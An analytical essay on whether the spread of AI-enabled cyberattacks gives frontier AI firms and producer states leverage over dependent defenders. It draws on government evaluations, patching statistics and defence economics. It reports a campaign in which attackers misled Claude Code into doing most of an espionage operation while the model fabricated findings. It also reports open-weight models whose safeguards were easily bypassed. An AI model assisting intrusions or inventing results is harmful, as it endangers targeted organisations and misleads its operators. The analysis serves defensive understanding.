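# Frontier AI firms and states as providers of security when attacks spread

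## How could the spread of AI-enabled attacks give frontier AI holders power?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few firms build them, in practice in the United States and China. Since 2025 the models have become able to find flaws in software and use them to break into computer networks, which used to take experienced specialists. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaws first. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to such models is therefore becoming part of national cyber defence. They add that the states hosting the developers, which they call producer states, can take this access away from all other states, the dependent states.

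If they are right, two kinds of frontier AI holder stand to gain as attacks spread: the firms that own the strongest models and the governments with legal power over those firms. They could come to supply protection that others cannot do without, and may then be able to ask for more than money in return.

A regional hospital with a small technical staff may depend on software from many suppliers for its records, scanners and payroll, some of it long out of date. That software contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. To break in, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects the hospital only once someone installs it. No patch exists for a zero-day, which is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about.

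Now suppose that AI agents probe the hospital's network around the clock, so cheaply that the attackers hardly care whether this particular hospital pays. The hospital would want an equally strong model to defend itself, but only a few firms offer one. Their best models are closed, meaning that users reach them only through the owner's service, which the owner can limit or end. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Both kinds need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and sellers charge for using the models by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. A small state with a power grid, a tax office and no AI developer of its own is in much the same position as the hospital.

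It is a long way from there to political power. Five claims all have to hold:

1. Attack ability spreads. Many attackers, and not just a few intelligence services, get the use of AI that can break into real systems. This fails if strong models stay out of their hands, or if the models do well in tests and badly against live networks.
2. Good defence needs frontier AI. This fails if ordinary measures such as prompt patching stop most AI-run attacks, or if a weaker model defends well enough.
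3. Clients have no adequate substitute. There is already one awkward case for this claim: when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company fended them off with the help of open-weight models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* recounts.
4. The supplier can withdraw or ration the service. An American export-control order in June 2026 led one developer to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide, so the power exists, though it does not reach a client who runs a downloaded model.
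5. Clients make political concessions to keep the service. They might instead pay a higher price, put up with more attacks, or judge that the supplier would never carry out the threat.

If the five claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are linked, however, because a strong open-weight model that helps criminals attack also gives the hospital an alternative to the closed model. Evidence that attacks are spreading through open models is therefore also evidence that clients don't have to rely on closed ones.

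### The GTG-1002 campaign

The first publicly reported case of a largely AI-run attack on many real targets dates from 2025. In November of that year Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the firm labelled GTG-1002, used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main escalations. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

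Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, reporting login credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. The attack was new in how much labour it saved the group. At its peak it ran at several operations a second, which no human team could match.

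Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service. The operators had misled the model about the purpose of the work. This hid them for a time, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days the firm traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic has an interest in promoting AI for defence, which its report recommends to security teams. But it had little to gain from reporting that its safeguards had failed for a while, or that its model made things up.

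Anthropic would have had nothing to detect if a group had run a downloaded model on its own machines. How far attack ability can spread without model owners detecting it therefore depends on how good open-weight models are. The best public evidence on that comes from government tests.

### Results on a simulated company network

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had long tested models on short security puzzles. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73 per cent of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete a year before. But each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sub-networks, with an attack path of 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model being tested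 starts with a foothold inside the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

Scores rose quickly. In AISI's first trials, Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version finished six and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

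| Model | Type | Complete runs | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | closed | 6 of 10 | – |
| Best American models as of July 2026 | closed | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | none | 11 |
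| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 1 of 10 | 17 |

One completion in ten is low compared with six or seven, but it was the first by an open-weight model. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. But it reached code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

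These figures overstate how well every model would do against a real network, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted way through. The testers had also switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so for a would-be attacker the difference between a closed model and Kimi K3 is smaller than the gap in their scores.

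AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, written before the institute had tested Kimi K3, found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

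At the current pace, a lag of a few months means a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, an open model four to seven months behind the leading closed model can complete tasks about a third to a half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a faster rate.

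### Open models since July

Kimi K3 did not lead for long. In August 2026 the Chinese firm Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai measured the model's ExploitBench score at 54.4 per cent. Z.ai may have run the benchmark differently from the two governments, so the comparison with Kimi K3's 32 per cent is only rough. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, in an evaluation published on 30 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

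Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had limited Mythos Preview to vetted defenders under Project Glasswing, so the contrast with an openly available model suits their employer. The security research firm Irregular gave a more measured assessment in October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still short of the leading closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*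 puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The lag has therefore persisted, at the upper end of AISI's range, while both open and closed models have become more capable.

Rankings of models may also understate what attackers can do with them. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth of eighteen models for attack ability. When it connected the model to a harness, software that links a model to tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 came close to Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* notes that the firm did not test open-weight models with well-tuned harnesses, but Booz Allen thinks fully capable combinations of the two probably already exist.

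Developers can choose to hold back the spread of AI-enabled attacks. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it did not want to extend the frontier of cyber ability with an open release. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a version without the filtering. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. General programming ability seems to bring considerable hacking ability with it, which limits how much developers can reduce the risk by filtering training data. In October, China's government also proposed export controls that would ban technology for AI-generated malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

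### Trailing-edge organisations

Cheaper attacks threaten some organisations more than others. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organisations, such as the large technology companies, from trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. Many firms fit the second description. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures according to which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

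Such neglect used to be a fairly reasonable bet. An attacker motivated by money goes ahead when the chance of success, p, times the payoff, V, exceeds the cost of the attempt, c:

p × V > c

Suppose a clinic would pay a ransom of $20,000 and an attack has a one in ten chance of succeeding (both numbers are invented for illustration). The expected return is $2,000, so if the attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the clinic is not worth attacking, even if it has done nothing to protect itself. AISI put the model cost of a full run on its simulated network at about $46 for GLM-5.2. Even if a real operation cost ten times as much, the clinic would now be worth attacking, although its defences have not changed. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled labour had been the limit on the number of attacks, because there were always far more vulnerable companies than trained people to attack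 them.

They also worry that if attackers can build exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known, a slow organisation that catches up with today's best practice will still be too late. An experiment from October 2026 supports this. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 of compute. It did so for six recent releases. In such cases, even a user who installs every update on the day it arrives is exposed for a while, and a business that takes a month to install it is exposed for a month longer.

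More defensive spending should help in principle. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe. In it, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a determined defender can eventually find them all. But the model assumes that the defender responds, and trailing-edge organisations tend to raise their spending only after they have been successfully attacked. They are also the most likely clients for protection run by someone else, which makes them central to the argument about power.

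### Old weaknesses, and a harder test

Much of what these organisations lack has little to do with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski take the threat seriously, but they find that basic security failings account for most successful intrusions, and that AI had not yet given attackers access to well-maintained systems. Frontier models also tend to use simple methods. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

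In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public agency that advises on and responds to attacks, warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, not new kinds of attack. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with the discovery of flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

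Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The two November statements are compatible if AI-assisted attacks have mostly replaced older methods rather than added to the total, though the second may simply reflect newer reports. The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they could not already have obtained.

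This is good evidence that attack ability is spreading, but it also weakens the claim that good defence needs frontier AI. If attackers get in through flaws that already have patches, the hospital needs someone to install those patches, and no AI company controls the supply of that labour. The work is growing, though, which will make it harder for hospitals that already could not keep up. Horne noted that large vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

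The strongest reason to doubt that basic care will remain enough came on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with better security controls and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the design followed many of the practices that agencies recommend. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

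OpenAI's safeguards were off for these runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The missing security team seems the more important limitation. In March the NCSC had found that attacks by the models then available were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and GTG-1002 was detected because of its sustained activity. A well-kept network may still withstand an attack if people are watching it, but an unwatched one looks a good deal less safe than it did in the summer, and few hospitals can pay for security analysts overnight.

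For now, only closed models have shown this level of ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone could download a comparable model between March and June 2027. AISI warned in its study of the lag that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. Filtering of the kind Moonshot tried could also lengthen the lag.

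## Does better cyber defence require the most compute?

A hospital, or a company it hires, can use a frontier model to search the hospital's systems for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. If using more tokens keeps turning up more weaknesses, the owners of the most compute can offer the best protection, and everyone else will have to buy it from them. A modest amount of compute may be enough if additional searching soon turns up few new weaknesses, or if something other than finding weaknesses limits defenders.

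### Outspending the attacker

The best evidence that extra tokens keep helping comes from AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI reported separately that no model completed the attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and describes the gains as log-linear, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount of progress, so each further step takes more tokens than the one before.

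In April 2026 the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) argued from AISI's first results, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, that to harden a system defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them. He compared this to proof of work, which Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies use to reward whoever does the most computation, regardless of ingenuity.

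Breunig put the price of one Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500, which is $125 per million tokens. The model completed three attempts out of ten, so a completed attack cost

10 × $12,500 ÷ 3 ≈ $41,700

Ten attempts is a small sample. With three successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, which would put the cost per success between $19,000 and $187,000. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records six completions in ten attempts for the later version, which halves the cost to about $20,800 if the price per attempt is unchanged. A defender who had budgeted to outspend the earlier version would therefore already have been spending too little.

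These are large sums for a clinic, but defenders can share them. Suppose that 1,000 organisations use the same program and that hardening it takes $1 million worth of tokens. Split equally, that is $1,000 each, while an attacker working alone would have to spend the whole million to search as thoroughly. Breunig therefore expects open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve, to remain important. Breunig argues that the companies relying on a popular component can together spend more on securing it than any one of them could spend on its own version. This was a reply to some programmers who had begun to suggest that companies should have AI rewrite small borrowed components to avoid depending on outsiders.

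He concedes that a flaw in a popular program is worth more to attackers, who will therefore spend more to find it. Attackers can also spread their costs, because an exploit for the shared program works against all 1,000 organisations and its owner can sell it to other criminals. The defenders' real advantage is that one fix makes the exploit useless once everyone has installed it.

A bigger problem with the argument is that AISI asked the model to take over a network, whereas hardening a program involves searching well-tested code for unknown flaws. An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, so it makes sense that a model with more tokens gets further. Searching the same code repeatedly may stop yielding new flaws much sooner.

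The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks that it does. In his view, repeated runs eventually exhaust every line of reasoning that a model can follow through a piece of code, and after that only a more intelligent model will find more. The disagreement comes down to one number. If a single run has a probability q of finding a given flaw, then M independent runs find it with probability

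1 − (1 − q)^M

When q is 1 per cent, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of success and 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance, but no number of runs is enough when q is zero. Breunig's rule therefore holds only if q is above zero for the flaws that matter. According to antirez, q is zero when a weak model looks for a subtle flaw. He concludes that the advantage will go to whoever has better models and gets them sooner. The hospital would then still depend on frontier AI, because it would need access to the best model and couldn't make up for the lack of it by buying more cheap tokens.

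### What small models can find

AISLE, a Prague company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, tested how much of this work needs a frontier model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Stanislav Fort gave small or cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

The main showcase was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One function copied incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite the memory beyond that space and take control of the machine. AISLE gave eight models only this function and an explanation of where its input came from, then asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A defender could buy more than 110 billion tokens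 from it for the price of one of Breunig's Mythos attempts.

The models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. Finding that flaw requires detecting that certain very large numbers can overflow and satisfy two contradictory conditions at once, which crashes the program. One of the eight models reconstructed the whole chain, and another reconstructed part of it. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

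Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. He divides the work into scanning a large body of code for functions worth examining, spotting flaws in them, checking and ranking the findings, and writing patches. Each task places different demands on a model. He argues that a defender with cheap models can afford to examine all the code, and that many adequate models doing so will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

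His critics object that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search before the models started. A real search begins with many thousands of files and no indication of which function matters. In its prompt for the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE also asked the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which reveals the central idea. When the code-scanning company Semgrep gave several models the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, none identified either flaw. Sanfilippo tried the OpenBSD flaw on the open-weight model that had done best in AISLE's test. He believes that weak models recognise familiar types of bug in suspicious-looking code without understanding how the pieces combine.

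The models also raise false alarms. After Fort published his results, a reader gave the repaired FreeBSD function to the smallest model, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested the models three times each on the original and the repaired code. Every model found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one of the six models in his published table cleared the repaired code in all three runs, and three never did. A model that called every function vulnerable would also have passed the test on the original code. Most of the models had correctly worked out how many bytes of space remained, so they were not just guessing. But a hospital that scanned all its software with them would get far more warnings than its staff could check. Fort accepts the result and says that the surrounding system has to filter out such errors.

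Fort's later reply, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, relies on flaws that the makers of widely used software have confirmed and publicly credited, rather than on isolated snippets. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of web traffic, disclosed 23 new flaws in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and AISLE had found 20 of them. In the April release, OpenSSL credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also found three flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own work there. Curl, a program that moves data between computers, runs on billions of devices. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl and Mythos Preview found one.

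This answers the complaint about isolated code well, because AISLE had to find these flaws in complete programs. It is weaker evidence that small models are enough, because AISLE combines several models, some of them closed, and has used Anthropic's. Credits for finding flaws also don't show how much either company spent looking for them, and Fort chose the comparisons for a product he sells. He doesn't claim to match Mythos at building exploits.

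Epoch AI, a research group with no such product, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, but that its lead at finding new ones was unclear. After Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model, 21 organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had also given the defenders a great deal of free usage, so they may have found more because they were looking harder. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better. A model that can build a working exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real.

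That advantage matters most to organisations with few specialists to check findings, but it does not make a frontier model necessary. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could run ordinary models on their own code and find plenty of vulnerabilities.

### When both sides spend more

So far attackers and defenders have taken turns. In practice better models reach both. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, whose model Murphy and Stone draw on, worked out the effect for zero-days with a simple formula. Let N be the number of flaws in a system. The attacker spends enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, with neither number above N. If both search at random, each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defender missed.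 The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is therefore

A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days (flaws the defender missed) when each side finds 10 flaws. The number rises to 25 when each finds 50, falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and reaches zero when each finds all 100. It rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and later falls because the defender has found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

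Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker's and defender's discoveries are unrelated, and they note that the defender does better if both tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap seems likely when everyone uses a handful of similar models. AISLE and Anthropic, for example, independently found the same flaw in OpenSSL. Their assumption that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime is harder to accept, since programmers change most software constantly and AI helps them write more of it. In the long run, the defender wins only by finding flaws faster than programmers create them.

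The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, whereas a real defender still has to write a patch and install it. Suppose that defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. The number of usable flaws in the attacker's hands becomes

A × (N − f × D) / N

This changes the result considerably, as the table shows for a program with 100 flaws.

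| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |

When both sides search equally hard, the attacker's total peaks at N/(2f) discoveries, where N is the total number of flaws and f is the share of their discoveries that defenders fix. If f is one half or less, the peak is at or beyond N, so better search tools on both sides keep helping the attacker until every flaw is found. On these assumptions, a general increase in compute can start to favour defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find.

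A defender can also limit what an attacker does with a usable flaw. Suppose an intruder has to get past several barriers, such as a second login check and a firewall between the payroll system and the scanners. If each barrier independently stops nine attempts in ten, one extra barrier cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts, and two cancel out a hundredfold increase. Real barriers are less independent, because a trick that defeats one may defeat another. Still, some defences let a hospital hold off a much richer attacker without matching its token budget.

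### Whose effort counts

Breunig's 1,000 organisations would each save money by sharing the hardening bill, but each would save more by letting the other 999 pay. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studied this problem with three simple models. In the first, security depends on the sum of everyone's effort, like a city wall built by many people. In the second, it depends on the lowest effort, like a wall that is only as good as its lowest point. In the third, it depends on the highest effort, like a city with several walls of which only the highest matters.

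Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if a shared system failed, a clinic would lose $100,000, and effort costs them the same. If security depends on the sum of their efforts, the bank keeps investing until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar. At that point, another dollar from the clinic would reduce the clinic's own expected loss by only a cent, so the clinic contributes nothing. Whether security depends on the sum or on the largest single effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free-ride. If security depends on the smallest effort, the bank gains nothing by doing more than the clinic, and the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

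Finding flaws in shared code depends mostly on the most capable searcher. One is enough, and a second who finds the same flaw adds little. The work therefore tends to fall to whoever can do it most cheaply or has the most to lose, such as a frontier AI firm or a large technology company. Left to themselves, these firms will do too little of it, because each considers only its own benefit. When 1,000 similar organisations use a program, an extra dollar spent on hardening it is worth 1,000 times as much to the group as to the member who pays.

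Even if cyber defence tends towards a single supplier, that supplier would find it hard to gain power by withholding fixes. Once a fix is in an open-source program, every user can install it, including states the supplier wants to pressure. The supplier can still choose which programs to search. It has a stronger hold over clients who need it to examine something private, such as a hospital's own network or software written for one ministry, because a search done for someone else won't protect those.

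Installing patches is closer to the minimum case, because an intruder can enter through the one machine that the hospital forgot to patch. The same is true of organisations that share a network or give a supplier remote access, since an intruder can reach one through another. Two unconnected clinics affect each other much less, so the model fits best inside a network and along its connections. Varian shows that adding participants makes a system less reliable in the minimum case and more reliable in the sum case. Giving more compute to the defenders who already have the most doesn't protect the forgotten machine unless someone uses it there.

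Varian also adds an attacker to the model, so that security depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's cost of effort is lower relative to what it would lose than the attacker's is relative to what it would gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If the reverse is true, the defender has to spend all it can. This qualifies Breunig's rule, because a defender with little compute can be safe if its attackers have little to gain.

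### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software gives a rough estimate of the fixed share f in practice. By 22 May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or about 6 per cent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026). In September the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and only 202 fixes. About two months later, in early November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and projects had fixed 15 more flaws, bringing the totals to 37,966 and 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

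The shares of flaws fixed, 6 per cent in May and 0.6 per cent later, are not comparable, because Anthropic's May total included only flaws it had reported to projects, while its later totals include everything its models had found. In September only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer, one of the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source program. Maintainers had fixed about 8 per cent of those, much the same share as in May. Most findings are therefore waiting for someone to check them before Anthropic passes them on, and most of those passed on are waiting for a maintainer to act.

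Even the 8 per cent figure is probably an underestimate. Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Mythos to repair their own software, and that these fixes are not counted. Anthropic also notes that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, so public records lag behind the work. But a delay of a few months can hardly explain the gap between 15 fixes and 12,000 findings. For open-source software, f looks well below one half.

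Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI finds. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers were exploiting only about 1% of them. In November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Many AI-discovered flaws may be minor or hard to exploit. Others remain secret, which protects users only until an attacker's model finds them too.

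People are the main limit in both queues. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not vulnerabilities, and someone had to read each one first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the code-hosting company GitHub and its owner Microsoft began with thousands of raw AI findings for six open-source projects and ended with 99 checked reports. AI can also write the patch, but less reliably. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet discusses the results of a study of AI-written patches that he helped run.

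Frontier models could shorten both queues by raising fewer false alarms and writing better patches, which would save maintainers time. This may be a stronger reason to want the best model than its ability to find more flaws, since a project with hundreds of unread reports gains little from a larger token budget for searching.

### The outages of November 2026

A patch still has to be installed after it is written, and installing it can cause damage. This risk grows with the number of patches. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. In the same month, an alert about flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, set off another rush to update.

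Then, between 11 and 17 November, several large American systems failed. Microsoft's email and office services went down, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble moving their money. On 17 November the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking, lost an internal network it uses for classified communications.

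Rushed patching clearly played a part in the last of these. The NSA said only that its network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. But *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to come back online, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a routine part of maintenance.

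The evidence that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws caused the other outages is much weaker. Stanciuc cites a report in The Washington Sun, based on three unnamed people, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that such fixes were to blame. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

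The NSA has plenty of computing power and specialists, but in this case its trouble began after someone had found the flaws and written the patches. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need for reliability as a disadvantage of defence. An attacker can usually retry an exploit that crashes, but a patch that crashes may cut a hospital off from its patients' records.

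The hospital can test each patch for a week before installing it, but it remains exposed during that week. Waiting has become more dangerous now that an open-weight model can turn a published fix into an exploit for about $1,000. More compute would help the hospital test faster, but it would still need someone who knows which machines the wards can spare and who can get them running again if a patch fails.

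## What do frontier firms offer defenders, and on what terms?

A hospital cannot get the strongest AI model for its defence just by paying for it. Anthropic and OpenAI put filters on the models they sell to the public. These filters block much security work, because a defender who wants to prove that a flaw is real asks for the same exploit as an attacker. Both firms run trusted-access programmes, which lift some of the filters only for customers the firms have vetted and give those customers some models that no one else can use.

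### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched its programme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They were to use it for defence, including searching their own and open-source code for flaws and testing their own systems by attacking them.

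Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage. After that, members pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Breunig's figure of $12,500 for one attempt on AISI's simulated network applies the higher price to every token. If the model read 90% of those tokens and wrote the rest, the attempt would cost $3,500.

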